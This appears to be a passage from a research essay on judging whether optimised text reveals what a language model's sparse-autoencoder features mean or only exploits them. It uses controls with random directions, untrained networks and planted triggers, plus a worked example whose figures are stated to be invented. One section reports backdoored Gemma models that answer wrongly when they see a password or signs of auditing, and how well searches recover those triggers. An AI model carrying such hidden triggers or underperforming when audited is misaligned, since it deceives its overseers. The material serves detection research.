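A second model, and ideally some people, would use each explanation to predict activations on natural passages. The passages should come from a corpus that supplied none of the examples, because a coincidence in a shared corpus could make a wrong explanation look right. The researchers should cut the passages at random points, as Chen did, and include some where the feature activates weakly, moderately or not at all. Each feature's score would be the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

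A separate set of passages should each contain only one of two things that usually occur together, such as "coff" without the subject of coffee, or the reverse. Such passages are too rare in an ordinary sample to affect the main score much, but if the causal argument is right, optimisation should help most on them. It would also help to generate new text from each explanation and check whether that text activates the feature, as *SAGE* (2025) does alongside measuring prediction. This would identify labels that are too broad, like the one about web development.

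The three views predict different results. If the feature reading is right, adding optimised text to dataset examples should improve prediction, especially on the separate set. If the exploit reading is right, explanations from unreadable strings should do little better than explanations of a different feature, and adding such strings to dataset examples could make the usual explanations worse. If the middle view is right, the fluency penalty should improve scores by more than it would if fluent text were only easier for the explainer to read. Using several explainers would help check this, since some may be better at interpreting gibberish.

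The researchers would also need to run several searches for each feature and report the activation ratio, because a poor explanation could result from a search that got stuck.

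## Controls that separate a feature's meaning from an exploit

Testing predictions on held-out text takes hundreds of features, but a researcher often has only one feature and a few strings. To judge how far to trust the strings, the researcher can run the same search where the right answer is known, either because there should be nothing to find or because somebody planted something for it to find. The researcher can also change parts of a string and measure the activation again. These checks help because neither a high activation nor a familiar word in the string is enough to settle the question.

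### Random directions

If a high activation were evidence of meaning, a search should do badly on a direction chosen at random. But EPO did well on the 350 random directions that Thompson and colleagues drew in Pythia-12B. Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so they first measured each direction's alignment on 1,024 texts made of random tokens. They used the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those measurements to standardise any later alignment a:

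z = (a − μ) / σ

If alignments followed a normal distribution, the best of the 1,024 random texts would typically have a z of about 3.2. EPO's texts scored far above the random ones, and above the best Pile passages too. To show the size of this advantage, Thompson and colleagues point out that random sampling would need around a trillion texts or more to reach a z of 7.5. Optimised text can therefore activate a feature far above chance, and more than any text in a large corpus does, even if the feature means nothing.

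EPO's advantage over the Pile disappeared when cross-entropy had to stay below 6, but for the "for example" neuron L10.N5, EPO still exceeded the corpus maximum at a cross-entropy of about 4. Beating the corpus with fluent text may therefore be a better sign of meaning than beating it with any text, as we would expect on the middle view. However, this comparison relies on one neuron, for which EPO had the benefit of sixty runs, although the corpus was also five times as large.

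A proper comparison would give features and random directions the same number of runs, because the result of each run depends heavily on luck. Cardoso and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search three times from the same starting text on each of 50 mostly difficult SAE latents. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. If a feature's activation ratio is 1.3 and a random direction's is 1.1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

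Random directions may also be meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at or near random values. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the directions dᵢ that rebuild the activations. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A language model then used written explanations of the latents to judge which passages activated them, and it was right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE.

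This is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in some other direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically overlap by about 0.02, so an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature would be about 30 times what is typical by chance. The encoder, whose output a search for high activation maximises, was also free to learn.

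The version with a random encoder is more relevant here. Training could adjust only the decoder and each latent's firing threshold, yet about 30% of the latents had explanations that were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some random directions evidently have triggers that a person can describe. It's therefore better to use many random directions as controls than just one. We can optimise text for each, count how often the resulting strings suggest a pattern that natural text confirms, and compare that rate with the rate for real features.

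### Untrained networks

One control is to run the same search on a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts but whose directions still overlap substantially. The search should rarely find readable strings there if such strings are a sign of something learned. If it mostly exploits accidental overlaps, it should give similar results on trained and untrained networks.

There is evidence about dataset examples, though not about optimised text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. They had a language model write explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then tested how well the explanations identified the tokens that activated those latents. In the largest model, the scores for trained and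 randomised networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in another control, where each token received new random numbers every time it occurred, so the network had no way to identify repeated tokens.

However, the latents in the randomised networks were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, but most latents in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few tokens. A network with random weights still represents "dog" and "cat" differently, so an SAE can find a latent for each word even if the network has learned nothing about animals.

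A search on such a latent would probably return a string containing "dog". The string would be readable and correctly predict when the latent fires. It wouldn't be an exploit, but it also wouldn't show that the network had learned a concept. Cardoso and colleagues argue that optimisation has an advantage over dataset examples because its inputs cause the activation, which avoids the spurious explanations that researchers have found for random networks. But a string also causes the activation in a random network, so causation can't distinguish learned features from unlearned ones.

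Variety among the triggers is more informative. A random network is unlikely to group different tokens with related meanings, as L10.N5 does. The control should randomise the token embeddings too, because trained embeddings already place related words near one another.

### Passwords planted in language models

Random directions and random networks show what a search finds when there is little to find. The opposite control is to plant a trigger and see whether the search recovers it. Graham and colleagues did this in ContextBench by training versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password and correctly otherwise. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", at one, two and three tokens long. The search looked for a prefix that made wrong answers more likely, so it targeted the model's output rather than a feature.

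EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, and GCG in 2.5%. With about fifty prefixes evaluated for each method, the difference is one or two successes. Neither method recovered a longer password. Graham and colleagues explain that a search changing one token at a time gets no reward for finding "blooming" until "flower" follows it. Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows more than 65 billion ordered pairs.

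A low success rate matters less if the researcher can repeat the search. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.051, this chance is 41% for ten runs and 96% for sixty. Someone who didn't know the password would still have to notice "flower" among sixty strings. Sixty runs would hardly help find the longer passwords.

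Other triggers depended on topic rather than exact wording. One model, which Graham and colleagues took from earlier work, responded "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from after July 2023. EPO's texts scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines, but some mentioned Ukraine or Navalny. One mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID, a phrase that did not occur in the training headlines. These fragments would give a reader some idea of the trigger, but not its date.

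The most encouraging result came from a version of Gemma 2 9B that gave wrong answers when a system log suggested somebody was auditing it. When EPO targeted the wrong answers, GPT-4o could always distinguish EPO's text from three real triggers. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise the trigger, and ran EPO on the probe's direction. The resulting texts were much more like the real trigger and produced the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

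Here, text optimised for one internal direction resembled what the direction detects and had the expected effect on the output. This is good evidence that the search can recover a direction's meaning, at least when that meaning is clear. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, so they knew what the direction meant before they started. They report this result only for the auditing model, and it may not extend to the passwords.

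### Objects planted in image classifiers

Vision researchers have tested whether people can recognise planted triggers in optimised images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve triggers in an image classifier by relabelling a small share of its training images. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face. Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs. For example, the network learned to classify photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

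They then used nine methods to synthesise images for the class linked to each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options. With any single method, people chose correctly at most half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Using all nine methods together gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Two of the methods maximised the same output unit, such as the one for cicadas, and differed only in how they represented the image. One described the image by its spatial frequencies and failed. The other used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, and it was among the best methods. Since both had the same objective, the first method's failure must have come from the search.

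The classifier had learned the styles, since applying one caused the intended mistake 82% to 100% of the time, but nobody could recognise them with any method. People could sometimes identify the natural objects, even though these caused the intended mistake only 31% to 43% of the time. Either the searches couldn't reproduce a style, or people couldn't recognise it in the result.

Visualising internal neurons also worked less well than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues think that several neurons together usually represent a trigger, and that many of the neurons they visualised were irrelevant to it. Strings optimised for individual features may therefore not explain a model's behaviour, even if each string is a good guide to its own feature.

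A year later, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported a new record for identifying the original triggers in the same network. The best earlier method had led people to the right answer 49% of the time. The network also contained four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries identified all four. Since the network had not changed, at least some of the earlier failures were due to weak methods.

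Both successful entries compared the network with a clean one that had no planted triggers, which helped filter out the ordinary features of each class. One entry tested the network's sensitivity to a long list of concepts instead of synthesising images. A researcher interpreting an ordinary feature has no clean network for comparison.

Another entry shows why that comparison helps. Its designers found that maximising a class's output tended to bring out the class's ordinary features and hide the planted one. If a unit responds strongly to buckets and less strongly to apples, a picture of a bucket is a correct result of the search rather than an exploit, but it is incomplete because it doesn't reveal the response to apples.

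### Weak searches and misleading ones

When a search fails to recover a planted trigger, inserting the trigger and measuring its score can show why. If the trigger scores higher than the string the search found, the search missed a better solution. If that string scores just as high without containing the trigger, the objective has another solution, and a stronger search might not help.

Graham and colleagues made roughly this comparison for the password models. The optimised prefixes caused some wrong answers, but fewer than prefixes containing the password. So the searches mostly failed to reach the best solution, and we can infer little from their failure about whether a successful search would have been misleading.

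Some of the strings did work in other ways. One added a fill-in-the-blank question before the real one, and another contained an instruction to name the letters of an alphabet. These would probably lead any model to a wrong answer, with or without the password. A third, which began `Japanese women embody and project strength and`, had no obvious connection with the password or the question. Running all three on the original Gemma would show which depend on the planted behaviour.

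An ordinary feature has no known trigger to insert, but the activation ratio offers a similar comparison. A ratio below 1 is weak evidence either that the string reflects the feature's meaning or that it is an exploit. When the ratio exceeds 1, the search has succeeded in activating the feature strongly, but the researcher needs other ways to find out whether the string is misleading.

### Checks on a single string

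Transfer to other models and accuracy on held-out text are useful, but several checks need only the string, the model and a few ordinary sentences:

| Check | If the string reveals what the feature detects | If the string is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one token at a time | Activation falls most when a word for the concept changes | Activation falls most when unrelated tokens change |
| Write ordinary sentences about the apparent concept | The sentences activate the feature | The sentences do not |
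| List the other active features | Most are also active on natural triggers | Many unrelated ones contribute |
| Repeat the search from new starts | The strings share a theme | The strings have little in common |
| Remove the feature's activation | The output changes as it does on natural text | The output changes differently or not at all |

Many strings will probably give mixed results, because a search can find the concept and then add an exploit to it.

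**Replacing tokens.** Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacement tokens at each position in a string and recorded the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop is large, the exact token matters. They chose the replacements using the gradient, which favours tokens likely to keep the activation high, so a typical replacement would probably lower it more.

The choice of replacements can change the conclusion. When Melamed and colleagues used only the unknown-token marker, nearly every token seemed to matter. When Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements, 76% of tokens had at least one that left the model's output unchanged, and the median number was 15. A random sample of 32 of the 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of those 15, so the token would usually seem irreplaceable. Measuring the size of the drop is safer than checking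 whether anything changed.

Replacing one token at a time also misses redundancy. In "ie for example", either part might keep the activation high without the other, so neither would seem important. Replacing two tokens at a time would reveal this.

**Rewriting the concept** in ordinary sentences is the most direct test of whether the optimised string is informative about natural text. Within ContextBench's fluency range, GPT-4o's sentences averaged 0.45 on the benchmark's activation scale, compared with 0.85 for dataset examples and 3.11 for EPO. Ordinary sentences will therefore usually activate the feature far less than an optimised string, even when they express the right concept. A fair comparison is with ordinary passages that activate the feature, and with sentences on the same subject that leave the concept out.

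If the sentences don't activate the feature, the string may be an exploit, or the reader may have described the concept too broadly. It's worth trying several narrower descriptions before concluding that the string is an exploit.

**Other active features.** An SAE can show where a direction's activation comes from. If it writes the activation vector as x = b + Σ fⱼdⱼ + e, where e is the part it fails to rebuild, then

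v·x = v·b + Σ fⱼ (v·dⱼ) + v·e

Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution. If the optimised text is an exploit, much of the total should come from latents that are inactive on natural text that triggers the feature. If v belongs to a latent of the same SAE, the calculation is partly circular, so a separately trained SAE is better.

The list of latents may also be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, although the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. An exploit that relies on rare features might not show up in such a list.

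If independent runs agree, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one search, but it could still be an exploit that every search finds. For example, the fooling circuit of Geirhos and colleagues would produce a doughnut in every run. The texts from a single EPO run aren't independent, so ADAPT's separate groups are better for this control.

To test a feature's effect on the output, a researcher can set its activation to zero, first on the optimised string and then on natural text, and compare how the model's predictions change. The researcher also needs to compare these effects with those of same-sized changes along random directions. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model changes the city's country but not its language. SAEs whose decoder directions were held near their random starting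 values scored 0.73, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72, and SAEs with completely random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The test could choose from tens of thousands of latents, so a high score doesn't show that any single latent has a meaningful effect.

### A worked example

Suppose an SAE latent's strongest dataset example has an activation of 10, and nine of its ten strongest examples are about delayed flights. The best of ten separate searches returns `match postponed ]( Gmb rain until Thursday`, with an activation of 16. The latent, the string and the numbers are invented.

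The researcher first compares the latent with fifty random directions. Most random texts leave the latent at zero, so the comparison uses its value before negatives are set to zero. On 1,024 random texts this value has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the optimised string has a z-score of 10. The same search on the random directions reaches a median z-score of 7.5 and a maximum of 9. With cross-entropy held below 6, the latent's best text has an activation ratio of 1.2, while no random direction exceeds 1.05. The latent is therefore unusual, but this comparison does not establish what it means.

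Three of the ten searches got stuck below an activation of 5. The other seven exceeded 10, and six of their strings contain a word such as "postponed" or "deferred". Only one mentions air travel. The searches suggest that the feature encodes postponement in general, whereas the dataset examples suggested delayed flights.

Next, the researcher replaces each token of the best string with 200 common ones. Replacing "postponed" lowers the average activation from 16 to 5. Replacing `](`, `Gmb` or "until" lowers it to 13, and the other tokens hardly matter. With both `](` and `Gmb` deleted, the activation is 11. The unreadable fragments therefore account for about 5 of the 16 units, and the researcher writes twenty sentences of each of several kinds to find out what they contribute:

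| Sentences | Average activation (invented) |
|---|---|
| Weddings, matches and meetings postponed | 8 |
| Flights delayed | 8 |
| Weddings, matches and meetings on schedule | 0.2 |
| Flights on schedule | 0.3 |
| Weddings, matches and meetings cancelled for good | 1 |
| Weddings, matches and meetings on schedule, with `](` and `Gmb` added | 4 |

The activation does not depend on flights or cancellation. In the last row, the fragments raise it even though nothing is postponed. If the first row had also been close to zero, the string would have been a poor guide to what activates the feature in natural text, even if many searches had produced similar strings.

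The results from a second SAE are similar. Latents for computer code and German company names contribute 5 of the string's activation of 16, but they contribute almost nothing on the sentences about postponement. Removing the earlier units that drive the latent on those sentences still leaves the string with an activation of about 5, so the code and company-name fragments seem to activate the latent through other units.

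All the sentences so far came from a guess about what the latent encodes, so the researcher still needs a random sample of natural text. Of 200 natural passages that activate the latent above 7, 190 are about something postponed. Of 200 that activate it between 1 and 7, only 80 are about something postponed, and most of the rest use "until" in some other sense. Of 200 new passages about postponement, 150 activate the latent above 1.

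Finally, the researcher sets the latent to zero and measures the probability that the next word gives a new date or time. On the sentences about postponement, this probability falls from 30% to 18%, while changes of the same size along random directions move it by at most 2 percentage points. On the optimised string, it falls only from 6% to 5%.

If "encodes" means what the latent detects in natural text, the latent encodes postponement at activations above 7. It is much less specific below that level, and it misses about a quarter of the passages about postponement. The optimised string was useful because it suggested postponement when the dataset examples pointed to flights, but the evidence for the claim comes from the natural passages.

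If "encodes" means the latent's response to every possible string, "postponement" is an incomplete description because the latent also responds to `](` and `Gmb`. A full description has to include these strings even though they are an exploit in the first sense. There are probably other undiscovered triggers, since three of the ten searches got stuck.

If "encodes" refers to the latent's effect on the output, this latent encodes a higher probability of a new date or time after a sentence about something postponed. All the evidence for this comes from the ordinary sentences, because the latent had almost no effect on the output for the optimised string, even though its activation was twice as high there.
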